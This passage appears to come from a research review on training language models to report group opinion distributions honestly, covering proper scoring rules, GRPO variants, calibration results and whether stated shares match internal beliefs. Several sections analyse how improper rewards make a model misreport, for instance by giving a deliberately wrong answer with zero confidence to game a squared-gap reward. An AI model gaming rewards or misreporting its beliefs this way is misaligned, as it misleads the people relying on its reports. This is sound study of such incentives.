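With two answers per batch, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. With the same number of answers, Team-GRPO cut the untrained model's error by more than half. Team-GRPO's errors hardly changed with batch size, as the theory predicts.

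With four or eight answers per batch, GRPO did slightly better than the untrained model. This is only a limited success, because the untrained model already gave nearly the same answer every time on 17% of the items, and GRPO raised this to 29% with four answers and 32% with eight.

The formula also predicted how concentrated each trained policy would be. Across 13 combinations of method and batch size, the predicted and measured shares of the most common answer had a correlation of 0.995, although the measured shares were 0.05 lower on average. This is strong evidence that GRPO's failure comes from its incentive and not from too little training. Team-GRPO, by contrast, favours a policy that matches the mean belief, so much of its remaining error probably comes from what the model doesn't know about opinion on new questions.

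Clipping, which limits how far one batch can change an output's probability, is a much smaller concern. Bereket and Leskovec found the same calibration whether the limit was loose or very tight. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, clipping and reusing each batch eight times moved the policy's probabilities by at most 0.074 in total, while the policies favoured by GRPO and Team-GRPO were at least 0.50 apart.

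### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Trainers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training on one task doesn't damage the model's other abilities. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this combined objective. Its probability for each output is proportional to

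starting probability × exp(reward/β).

The most honest report therefore gains the most probability, but it may remain uncommon if the starting model rarely gave it. Suppose a model states 50% in nine of ten outputs and 36% in the other, and its mean belief is 36%. With shares written as proportions, the expected squared gap is 0.0196 smaller for a report of 36% than for a report of 50%. The best policy then reports 36% only 12% of the time when β is 0.1, 44% of the time when β is 0.01, and almost always when β is 0.001. The result depends on the size of β relative to the reward, so a trainer who switches from proportions to percentage points but keeps the same β makes the penalty 10,000 times weaker relative to the reward.

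When the policy plays a respondent, the penalty for moving away from the starting model changes the distribution of its answers. Suppose the starting model says "agree" 5% of the time and the trainer uses squared distance with a correct update. The best share of "agree" answers is then 30.7% with the penalty weight β at 0.1 and 35.4% with β at 0.01, compared with 36% without the penalty. A reader who sees 30.7% can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model's belief and how much from the penalty keeping it close to the starting model's answers.

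A trainer can choose the reward so that the penalty no longer distorts the result. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that if each answer earns β times the logarithm of its target share divided by its starting share, the best policy matches the target exactly. For a known target of 36%, "agree" would earn β ln(0.36/0.05) and "disagree" would earn β ln(0.64/0.95). Each answer's reward is fixed, yet the best policy is a mixture, because always giving the higher-reward answer would raise the penalty by more than it raised the reward.

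This method is safe only if the policy has no uncertainty about the target. The combined objective equals −β times the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the policy's answers. In the running example, the best share is therefore 33.9%, and an answer that no respondent chose has an infinitely negative reward.

Several of the experiments here avoid the issue. Gao and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* train without this penalty, and Bereket and Leskovec set β to only 0.001 in their gene experiment.

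### Probability floors

Trainers who use the log score need a way to avoid infinite penalties. A floor inside the reward makes the score improper, as the example with a 1% floor showed. Ye and colleagues use a floor of 0.1% in their log-score runs, and prove that a model does better by reporting zero for an outcome it believes is less likely than the floor. With two options, by the same calculation as for the 1% floor, this holds for any belief up to about 0.27%. A lower floor distorts reports over a smaller range of beliefs, but some distortion remains.

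Bereket and Leskovec limit the reports instead of the reward. Their prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 99, which gives every valid report a finite score without changing the scoring rule. A policy that believes 36% still does best by reporting 36%. One that believes 0.3% has to report 1%, but readers who know the limits can allow for that. The limits restrict reports more when a question has more options. With ten options, a minimum of 1% each means that no option can have more than 91%.

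A third method is to mix the report with equal shares before scoring it. Suppose the trainer scores 0.98r + 0.01 instead of the reported share r. The policy then scores highest when the mixture equals its belief, so it reports 1.02% if it believes 2%, and 35.7% if it believes 36%. The trainer can correct this completely by publishing the mixture instead of the report.

### An added accuracy reward

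Developers often want a model to give the right answer as well as honest probabilities, so they add a reward for accuracy. Whether this is safe depends on whether the model states its probabilities separately from the answer.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model states its confidence separately. It earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the squared gap between its confidence and that result. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p, because only the squared gap depends on the confidence. The expected reward is then

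p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer it thinks most likely and state its true confidence in it.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the squared gap, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), and the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. The log score has the same problem even with the accuracy reward, because the expected reward is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. The paper shows that other proper rules can replace the squared gap if their scores are bounded.

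In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from some prompts. The table compares the model before training, after training for accuracy alone, and after training on the combined reward. The "New tasks" figures are averages over six other datasets.

| | Untrained | Accuracy only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
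| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, new tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, new tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than the prompt, which told the model to analyse its uncertainty. The model trained for accuracy alone still had an error of 0.34 when given the same prompt. On new tasks, the model trained with the combined reward still had a large error, 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

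A model's confidence in one answer doesn't show how it would divide the remaining probability among the others, so when Ye and colleagues tested a model trained on a similar reward, they had to divide it equally. A survey question with four options needs a reward that scores all four predicted shares.

A trainer can add an accuracy bonus to such a reward if the bonus is also proper. For example, the trainer could give a fixed bonus when the option with the largest reported share matches a random respondent's answer. This bonus isn't strictly proper on its own, but the model's mean belief is still its single best report when the bonus is added to the Brier score.

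A bonus for naming the survey's majority is riskier. Suppose a policy assigns probability 0.6 to 45% agreement and 0.4 to 90%. Its mean belief is 63% agreement, but it assigns probability 0.6 to the majority disagreeing. Reporting just under 50% raises the chance of earning the bonus from 0.4 to 0.6 and raises the expected squared gap by 0.0169. A bonus of 0.1 is enough to make the false report score better, because the higher chance of earning it adds 0.02 to the expected reward.

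When the policy plays a respondent, its answer is also its report, so a reward for accuracy competes with the reward for matching the distribution. Suppose the trainer uses squared distance with a correct update and adds w points whenever an answer matches a random respondent's. If the policy's mean belief is that 36% of the group agrees, its best share of "agree" answers is 36% − 7w percentage points, with a minimum of zero. That share is 29% when w is 1 and 22% when w is 2. When w is 1, the policy also does best if it never gives a view held by less than a sixth of the group.

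Ma and colleagues use this approach to balance accuracy on individual responses against fit to the group's distribution. To get both without the conflict, a trainer can use one prompt to ask for the most likely answer and another to ask for an answer drawn at random from the group, and reward only the first answer for accuracy.

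## What training experiments show about calibration

A proper reward makes the honest report the best one, but a developer still has to check what the trained model reports. No one can observe its beliefs directly, so researchers compare its reports with surveys. A model is calibrated about group opinion if its reported shares match the observed shares on average, over many questions and groups. For example, across all the cases in which a calibrated model reported 36% agreement, the observed shares average 36%, even if they range from 10% to 70%.

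Poor calibration can be a sign of an improper reward. Under total variation, the policy in the running example reports 20% on questions where the observed shares average 36%, and a plot of observed against reported shares would show the gap. Mistaken beliefs can cause the same gap, so the plot alone doesn't prove that the reward caused it.

(Cao and colleagues use "calibration" for a match with people's answers on each question. That is a stricter demand than a match on average.)

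### Calibration and sharpness

A model can be calibrated and still ignore the group it is asked about. Suppose there are ten equally large groups, and 20% of people agree with a statement in six of them and 60% in the other four. A model that reports 36% for every group is perfectly calibrated, because 36% of all the people agree.

Proper scores do penalise this model, though not for its calibration. Let r be a reported share and c(r) the average observed share over all cases with that report. If the penalty is the squared gap between the report and one respondent's answer, its average is

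average of (r − c(r))² + average of c(r)(1 − c(r)).

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures sharpness, which is how concentrated the reports are. For a calibrated model, c(r) equals r, so the second term gets smaller as the reports get closer to 0% or 100%.

| Model | Reports for the two kinds of group | Calibration error | Second term | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
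| Knows the groups | 20% and 60% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 10% and 70% | 0.010 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| Ignores the groups | 36% and 36% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Rounds to certainty | 0% and 100% | 0.088 | 0.192 | 0.280 |

The model that exaggerates is miscalibrated but still scores better than the calibrated model that ignores the groups. The model that rounds to certainty has the sharpest reports and the worst score, so sharpness is desirable only in a model that is also calibrated.

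Every proper score splits this way, with its own divergence in place of the squared gap. Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance don't split this way, so an average of either can't show how much of a model's error is miscalibration. Most studies that train models on opinion surveys report only such averages.

### Ma and colleagues' experiment

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer as individual members of Pew's survey panel. Each prompt lists up to twelve traits of a real respondent, such as age, religion and political party. The model reasons briefly before it picks an answer. The training data contain 169,125 answers to 174 questions. One test used the same questions with new respondents, and another used 65 new questions from a later survey of the same panel.

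The reward has a distributional part, an accuracy part and a small bonus for the right format. For every question and group, the trainer keeps a running average of how often the model gives each answer when it plays members of that group. To compute the distributional part, the trainer picks one of the respondent's groups at random and subtracts the model's share for the chosen answer from the survey's share in that group. If 36% of Republicans agree and the model has been agreeing 50% of the time as a Republican, "agree" scores −0.14 and "disagree" scores +0.14. With ordered options, the trainer compares cumulative shares, so a lower answer gets a higher reward if the model's answers have been too high on the scale. The accuracy part adds one point if the model's answer matches the respondent's.

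The distributional part of the reward would be proper on its own, because it follows the slope of the squared distance or, for ordered options, of the ranked probability score's divergence. But the accuracy part competes with it. If 36% of the group agrees and a respondent's profile adds no further information, the two parts balance when the model agrees 22% of the time.

The training algorithm further weakens the distributional part of the reward because it divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards in each sample batch. Suppose the model agrees 14 percentage points too often on a two-option question. If the respondent agreed, "agree" earns 0.72 more reward than "disagree"; if the respondent disagreed, "disagree" earns 1.28 more than "agree". Dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences equal, so the update is the same as with accuracy alone. This happens for any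 gap under 50 percentage points, provided all eight outputs are valid. The distributional part can therefore affect training almost only on questions with three or more options.

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with four alternatives:

- The untrained model received the same prompts.
- Accuracy-only training used the same method without the distributional part.
- Supervised training used forward KL, adapted from Suh and colleagues.
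- A "blind" baseline drew answers from each question's overall shares, whoever the respondent was.

They measured accuracy on individual answers and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over questions and groups. For both the model's answers and the survey, they also calculated how far each group's shares differ from the overall shares, then correlated the two sets of differences. This subgroup correlation is near zero if the model's differences between groups are unrelated to the real ones.

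| Method | Accuracy | Divergence | Subgroup correlation | Accuracy, new questions | Divergence, new questions | Correlation, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline | 46.4% | 0.0071 | −0.001 | 51.3% | 0.0062 | 0.012 |
| Untrained | 39.9% | 0.1688 | 0.218 | 51.5% | 0.1198 | 0.231 |
| Forward KL | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.077 | 45.9% | 0.0309 | 0.062 |
| Accuracy only | 51.6% | 0.1036 | 0.301 | 53.5% | 0.1030 | 0.310 |
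| Combined reward | 52.4% | 0.0679 | 0.329 | 53.1% | 0.0879 | 0.328 |

(On new questions, the blind baseline uses the test survey's own overall shares, which no model could have known.)

Adding the distributional reward to accuracy-only training cut the divergence by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. The subgroup correlation rose slightly in all three pairs of training runs. In the survey, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said easy legal access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence. The model trained with the combined reward gave this answer 51% of the time when answering as a Democrat and 25% as a Republican. After accuracy-only training, the figures were 46% and 50%, which reverses the difference between the parties.

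More surprisingly, the forward-KL model had a divergence of 0.0075, about a ninth of the combined reward's, but a subgroup correlation of 0.077, well below the untrained model's 0.218. The blind baseline, which uses no demographic information, had an even lower divergence. Divergence is a weak measure of group differences here because most groups answer much like the public as a whole. The blind baseline removes 96% of the untrained model's divergence, so telling groups apart could remove at most the remaining 4%.

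### Why a proper loss can produce this result

These results are consistent with forward KL being a proper loss. The expected loss is lowest when the model reports its mean belief about the target, and in this experiment the target hardly depended on the traits in the prompt.

The forward-KL prompt lists the respondent's whole profile, but the target is the histogram for just one of the respondent's groups, drawn at random. For a Republican Protestant woman from the South, the target may be the histogram for Republicans, Protestants, women, Southerners or everyone. The prompt doesn't indicate which group was drawn, so the best report is the average of all these histograms.

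That average removes most of the difference between the parties. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats agree, the parties are equally large, and no other trait matters. A Republican has thirteen possible targets, one for each of twelve traits and one for the overall group. The party target is 60% and the other twelve are 40%, so the best report is their average, 41.5%. For a Democrat it is 38.5%. An honest model would therefore report a difference of about three points between the parties, when the actual difference is 40.

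Shrinking every difference by the same factor wouldn't by itself lower a correlation, but the test relied on sampled answers, which are noisy. On the gun question, the test used eight answers for each of 31 Republicans, giving a standard error of about three points. A 1.5-point difference from the overall share would mostly disappear in that noise. This training target should therefore produce a low subgroup correlation even if the model contains a lot of information about Republicans.

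The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the forward-KL model had a different starting point and training schedule from the models trained by reinforcement learning, and it answered without reasoning first.

Suh and colleagues used the same loss, forward KL, with a prompt that names only one group and that group's histogram as the target. To test whether their model used the group's name, they asked it about one education level and compared its report with the answers of people at another. In the survey, people's answers differ more the further apart their education levels are. The trained model reproduced this pattern, even for four education levels absent from its training data, and the untrained model didn't, so the training did teach the model to tell groups apart.

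The subgroup correlation doesn't measure the size of group differences, so a model that exaggerated every difference fivefold would have the same correlation as one that got the sizes right. A developer who rewarded this correlation would encourage caricature, so it is useful only alongside a proper score.

### How much models learn about particular groups

Suh and colleagues trained models on 3,229 questions and 22 groups. On OpinionQA, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.138–0.173, depending on the model, to 0.094–0.106. Predicting equal shares for all options would score 0.178. The models also improved on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and on groups missing from the training data. A rival method that targets the most popular answer reduced errors about that answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than predicting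 equal shares.

A large part of such gains can come from learning how people answer surveys in general. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing the country in each test prompt with a random one. Averaged over their seven models, similarity (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) rose from 0.707 before training to 0.816 after it. With the wrong country in the prompt, the trained models still averaged 0.789, so about three-quarters of the improvement didn't depend on naming the right country.

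The models' predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers did, with or without training. This limits their use for comparing countries, but it isn't a sign of misreporting, because a model that is unsure how two countries differ should report similar shares for both.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* shows how much an even simpler correction can improve a model's answers without adding any knowledge. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on OpinionQA with cross-entropy, which is the log score averaged over respondents, lowered the average Wasserstein distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Changing only the sampling temperature, with one setting for all questions, lowered it from 0.22 to 0.17. This made every answer distribution flatter or sharper by the same rule and achieved more than half of the gain from training.

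Training on one topic, such as religion or technology, also improved the model on nearly every other topic. The improvement was largest when the topics were related, such as politics and trust in institutions, so the model probably learned something about opinions as well as the general shape of survey answers.

The same paper applies cross-entropy to *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books. When answers have several tokens, the loss is no longer proper for an uncertain model, because it gives each possible beginning of an answer the same weight, however many people's answers begin that way. Suppose a model thinks two surveys are equally likely. In one, 90% of people say "umbrella", and in the other, 10% say "umpire". No other answer in either survey starts with "um". The model's mean belief is 45% "umbrella" and 5% "umpire", but the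 loss is lowest when it reports 25% for each. Weighting each beginning by the share of people whose answers start that way would fix this.

Training on *Family Feud* reduced total variation on new questions by only seven points, to 0.67. It also made the model break off about one in three short stories early and tell jokes without punchlines.

### Correcting reports after the fact

A developer can also correct a model's reports without changing the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression that predicts an option's survey share from the share the model reports, with squared error as the loss. They then rescaled the predictions to add up to one. Before the rescaling, the best such regression replaces each reported share r with c(r), the average observed share when the model reports r. This replacement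 removes the calibration error but adds no information about the group.

Across 15 models, three surveys and three answer formats, the correction improved a score based on Wasserstein distance by 16.3% on average. It helped in 94.8% of settings, although some groups' scores got worse. The correction needed only one to ten example distributions. For the largest model in each of five families, the score for stating percentages rose from 81.1 to 86.2 out of 100 after the correction. Naming the group in the prompt raised the score by only about one point.

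Some of the corrected reports may contain no information. On the World Values Survey, with prompts that name no group, nine of the 15 corrected scores for these five models are exactly 80.3. The simplest explanation is that the regression predicted the same share whatever the model had reported, so every option had an equal share after rescaling. Most of those nine scores were between 44 and 75 before the correction, so replacing the model's report with equal shares would have counted as a large improvement.

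Sharpness can also improve separately from accuracy. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers drawn from a model agree, and divided this by how often two members of the group agree. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too concentrated. Before training, three of their four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large surveys. After cross-entropy training on about 3,000 examples of individual people's answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. The fourth model initially got worse when trained on very little data, with its ratio on the General Social Survey rising to 2.22.

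A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model reports the right shares. A model that reports 64% agreement when the truth is 36% has a ratio of exactly 1. An honest model that is unsure about the group should have a ratio slightly below 1. In the running example, the chances of a match are 0.539 for the model and 0.616 for the group, so the ratio is about 0.88.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's chance of agreement differs from the group's by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence. Training that brings forward KL close to zero must therefore correct the concentration too. But the bound is loose, since a forward KL of 0.04 still allows a difference of 0.2.

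### Reinforcement learning on stated distributions

Srewa and colleagues trained three small models with PPO, which predates GRPO. They based the reward on the Jensen–Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance between the model's stated distribution and the group's actual one. On OpinionQA, the models scored between 0.681 and 0.763 before training, where 1 is a perfect match. After training with the team's method of weighting groups, the two larger models reached 0.872 on new questions.

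These results show that a small model can learn from such a reward, but they don't show whether its reports are honest. The model improved on the same score it was trained on, and shifting its reports toward the median would also raise that score. Both the training and the test compared reports with another model's predictions, not with the survey itself. Because the model gave one report for all the groups, the experiment also can't show whether the model could tell them apart.

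The table compares the training studies' objectives and results. "Proper" describes the objective alone, before any effects of the training algorithm.

| Work | Objective | Proper? | Result on its own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | forward KL | yes | Wasserstein distance from 0.138–0.173 to 0.094–0.106 |
| Cao and colleagues | forward KL | yes | average similarity from 0.71 to 0.82 |
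| *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* | cross-entropy | yes for one-token answers | Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13 |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | squared error, then rescaling | yes before rescaling | score 16.3% higher on average |
| Skobelev and colleagues | cross-entropy | yes | concentration within 10% of the human level |
| Ma and colleagues | gap from group shares, plus accuracy | no | divergence from 0.169 to 0.068 |
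| Srewa and colleagues | Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein | no | OpinionQA score from 0.681–0.763 to 0.780–0.872 |
| Gao and colleagues (Team-GRPO) | squared distance | yes | squared distance from 0.197 to 0.074–0.081 |

The rows are not a contest between proper and improper objectives, because the studies differ in their models, data, answer formats and measures.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model by reinforcement learning on the same opinion questions, once with a proper reward and once with an improper one. Gao and colleagues compared training algorithms under a single reward. Arabi and colleagues compared rewards, but mainly on prompts that state the target distribution, so the model had nothing to be unsure about.

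The closest evidence comes from supervised training. Suh and colleagues compared training on forward KL with training on Wasserstein distance and found little difference in the Wasserstein distance of the results. Cao and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with four losses. Average similarity, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.823 with forward KL, 0.778 with cross-entropy, 0.771 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.756 with Wasserstein distance.

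Training on forward KL, a proper loss, gave better results than training on Jensen–Shannon divergence, an improper one, but probably not because forward KL is proper. As in Bellemare and colleagues' experiment with songs, training on the improper loss gave worse results even when measured by that loss. The cross-entropy result is another reason for caution. Against a full histogram, cross-entropy differs from forward KL only by a constant, so the two should train the same model. If Cao and colleagues used the full histogram, the gap of 0.045 between the two comes from something other than the incentive, and it is nearly as large as the gap between forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

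A controlled experiment would start from one model that states percentages for a named group and train separate copies of it, each using squared distance, total variation, Wasserstein distance or Jensen–Shannon divergence as the reward. Researchers would scale the rewards by fixed amounts so that all copies learn at a similar speed. They would have to avoid dividing rewards by their standard deviation, because this gives squared distance the same incentive as total variation. They would also need several runs per reward to measure how much results vary by chance.

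The hardest part is knowing what the model believes, and using invented groups would make this easier. Suppose the training data include many questions about a fictional town, and their wording doesn't show which answer is popular. On 60% of the questions, 20% of residents agree, and on the other 40%, 60% of residents agree. A model that has learned this pattern has the belief in the running example. On new questions about the town, it should report 36% if the reward is squared distance, 34.9% if it is Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 20% if it is total variation or Wasserstein distance.

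The researchers could then repeat the training on real surveys, score every copy with every measure, and plot observed shares against reported ones. If the incentive matters, the copy trained on total variation should have the lowest total variation and a higher squared distance than the copy trained on squared distance. It should also report too little support for rare opinions, because the median is usually below the mean when most of the possible shares are near zero. If the copy trained on total variation does worse on both measures, the more likely cause is that total variation is hard to train on. Swapping the group names in the prompts, as Cao and colleagues did with countries, would show how much each copy had learned about particular groups.

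Real surveys could reveal only the larger distortions. If the model's uncertainty is like that in the running example, the average observed share over 100 independent questions has a standard error of about two points, which is small enough to detect total variation's 16-point distortion. Detecting Jensen–Shannon divergence's 1.1-point distortion would take about 2,400 questions, more than the 1,498 in OpinionQA.

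## Whether the report matches what the model has learned

Calibration compares a model's reports with surveys, while honesty compares them with what the model itself has learned. An honest report can therefore be wrong, and an accurate one can differ from the model's internal estimate. Under a strictly proper reward, the honest report earns the most. Concluding that the trained model is honest takes four more premises:

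- The model has a belief about the group.
- Training reaches the policy with the highest expected reward.
- What the model learns on the training questions carries over to new ones.
- The belief is what produces the report.

None of these follows from propriety.

### Whether the model has a belief

Bergstrom and Ogbunu, cited in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), insist that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense. A narrower doubt is that a model has only dispositions to answer. On this view, if it answers 36% to one prompt and 20% to another, there is no fact about which figure it believes. An entry on Oliver's Notes, a personal website, makes the related point that "the model knows X" is shorthand for saying that a particular method can read X from the model's internal activity.

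Liang and colleagues reply that a system can have an "effective belief", meaning the way it internally represents reality. But they measure this belief by the probability of the first token when the model answers a multiple-choice question, and that probability is itself an answer in another format. A sceptic could therefore accept the measurement without agreeing to call the result a belief.

A better reply is that some internal states function as beliefs. The 2025 paper *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* examines models that write from the perspective of US lawmakers. It uses probes, which are simple predictors that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict each lawmaker's ideology from the activity of certain attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text). The same probes also predict the slant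 of news outlets that the model imitates, and altering the heads' activity steers what the model writes. A disposition to answer one prompt in one way wouldn't explain these results. Still, representing ideology falls short of estimating that 36% of a group agrees.

A model's estimates of group opinion should at least be consistent with each other. A model that reports 30% agreement for women and 42% for men should report 36% for a group split evenly between them. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, proposes quality checks like this, which need little or no survey data.

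The estimate should also stay the same when the layout changes. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) generated 32 million answers to political surveys with ten models and eight ways of asking. It reversed the order of the options and replaced their full text with letters, then measured how often a model's top answer stayed the same, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. For stated percentages, agreement was 0.07 in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.41 in those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.60 in those with 32 to 70 billion. For first-token probabilities, it was just 0.27 in the largest models. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the larger models' stated percentages as beliefs, but this is hard to justify for the smallest models, whose answers depend mostly on the layout.

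The incentive argument holds whether or not the model has an inner belief, because a strictly proper reward pushes the model toward reporting the average outcome over all the questions it can't tell apart. Checking whether the report also matches an inner belief requires asking the model in other ways or examining its internal activity.

### Stating percentages and playing a respondent

A model with a single belief about a group should express it in every answer format. Meister and colleagues tested this with five models on 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read certain books. Their "knowledge-to-simulation gap" is the percentage by which total variation rises when a model writes a string of 30 answers instead of stating percentages.

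| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 35% |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |

Some of this gap is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the correct distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. If the noise and the model's own error combine roughly as independent errors do, noise alone would produce a gap of about 8% for GPT-3.5 and 12% for Opus. That accounts for most of GPT-3.5's gap but little more than a quarter of Opus's.

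In another test, Meister and colleagues told the model the probability that a biased coin lands heads and asked it to flip the coin. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that probability, whereas its stated percentages and its strings of 30 flips were much closer. Ignorance can't explain the failure, and the model had nothing to conceal, so it looks like a missing skill. Arabi and colleagues showed that training can supply that skill.

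Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions post-trained as assistants. The models answered 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, for the public and for six groups. When they played respondents, they replied in free text, and another model sorted the replies into the answer options. The table gives the total variation distance from the survey results. Equal shares for all options would score 0.271.

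| Model | Stating, base | Stating, post-trained | Playing, base | Playing, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Post-training improved the stated percentages in two of the three pairs, but in all three it made the answers the models gave when playing respondents much worse. The differences between groups in those answers grew from about 70% of their real size in the base models to about twice their real size after post-training. A loss of knowledge can't easily explain the worse answers, because the stated percentages mostly improved.

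Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant imitating a respondent, and that this narrows the range of answers. They also mention the simpler possibility that post-training just makes outputs less varied. The prompts for the two kinds of model differed, which could explain some of the difference.

The formats that Liu and colleagues compared differ mainly in how evenly they spread probability across answers. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), people's answers to the World Values Survey averaged 0.77. The models' stated percentages averaged 0.83 to 0.87, and their token probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51. The top answers in the two formats were about equally close to people's top answers.

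An honest model that is unsure about a group should report a flatter distribution than the group's own, and the stated percentages are indeed flatter. The token probabilities are more concentrated than the group's distribution, so they can't be the mean beliefs of a calibrated model.

Liu and colleagues call the stated percentages the model's knowledge and the token probabilities its behaviour. One of their results casts some doubt on these labels. For six models and two tests of cultural knowledge, they correlated, across 11 countries, a model's test score for each country with how closely its answers matched that country's survey. In nine of the twelve cases, the correlation was higher for token probabilities than for stated percentages. Correlations over 11 countries are noisy, but these give no reason to treat stated percentages as the better measure of what a model knows.

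One proposal is to mix the model's stated percentages with its token probabilities. Across six models and three datasets, the mixture had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone. However, total variation from the survey rose from 28.8 to 33.8 points. The mixture therefore describes what the model will answer more accurately, but describes the group less accurately. Since the mixing happens outside the model, it doesn't make the model more honest.

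### Dishonesty or separate abilities

A gap between formats is evidence of dishonesty only if both prompts ask for the same thing, and often they don't. When the group is a country, Liu and colleagues ask for a single answer from "a typical respondent from Mongolia". If 64% of Mongolians disagree with a statement, the typical respondent disagrees, so a model that answers "disagree" every time is correct.

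Neither prompt in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* uses the word "typical". One asks for the opinion of a randomly selected individual, with a sentence about the beliefs that motivate it. The other asks for the group's distribution and tells the model to infer its mean and spread. The first prompt may favour views that are easy to justify, because the model has to give reasons for them.

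The best format depends on the task, even when the prompts match. Ahnert and colleagues found that making the model choose one option worked best overall for predicting individuals, while having it state percentages worked best for matching subgroups.

Separate abilities explain most of these gaps better than misreporting does, because the gaps also appear when the prompt states the probabilities and in models that no one has trained to match a survey. A gap would be much stronger evidence of misreporting if it appeared during training on an improper reward and in the direction that the reward favours. In the running example, the stated share would fall to 20% after training on total variation, while the share in other formats stayed near 36%.

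### Reaching the optimum and carrying it over

Training often stops short of the best policy. GRPO can favour a different report from the one the reward favours, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy close to it. Even without these problems, the expected value of a proper reward barely changes near the honest report. In the running example, the expected squared gap is 384 squared percentage points for an honest report of 36% and 393 for a report of 39%. Training noise can easily hide a difference of 2%, so a developer can expect honesty to within a few percentage points at best.

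The third premise is about questions the model hasn't trained on. A model that has memorised the training histograms earns full reward without reporting a belief it is uncertain about, so training gives it no practice at doing so. There is some evidence that calibration gets worse on unfamiliar material. The model in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for instance, was much less well calibrated on new tasks than on the one it trained on.

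A model can report its beliefs about a group honestly and still be wrong, because what it learned from other groups may not carry over. Suh and colleagues found that their model was poor at predicting the answers of people whose race or ethnicity the survey records as "Other". They suspect that the opinions of such a mixed group are hard to infer from those of White, Hispanic, Black and Asian respondents.

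### Whether the estimate drives the report

*Inside-Out*, a study of factual questions, defines knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. It measures how often a score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. If a score based on the model's internal computations does this more often than one based on its token probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

Models' internal activity also seems to contain information about group opinions that their outputs don't reflect. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang used probes to predict the answers of 22 demographic groups from models' internal activity. The predictions were 52% to 66% better aligned with the survey than the models' own outputs. The researchers traced the discrepancy to the last step of the computation, which turns internal activity into token probabilities. They also found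 features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the outputs toward or away from those groups' answers. Similarly, *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses internal representations to improve predictions of people's preferences.

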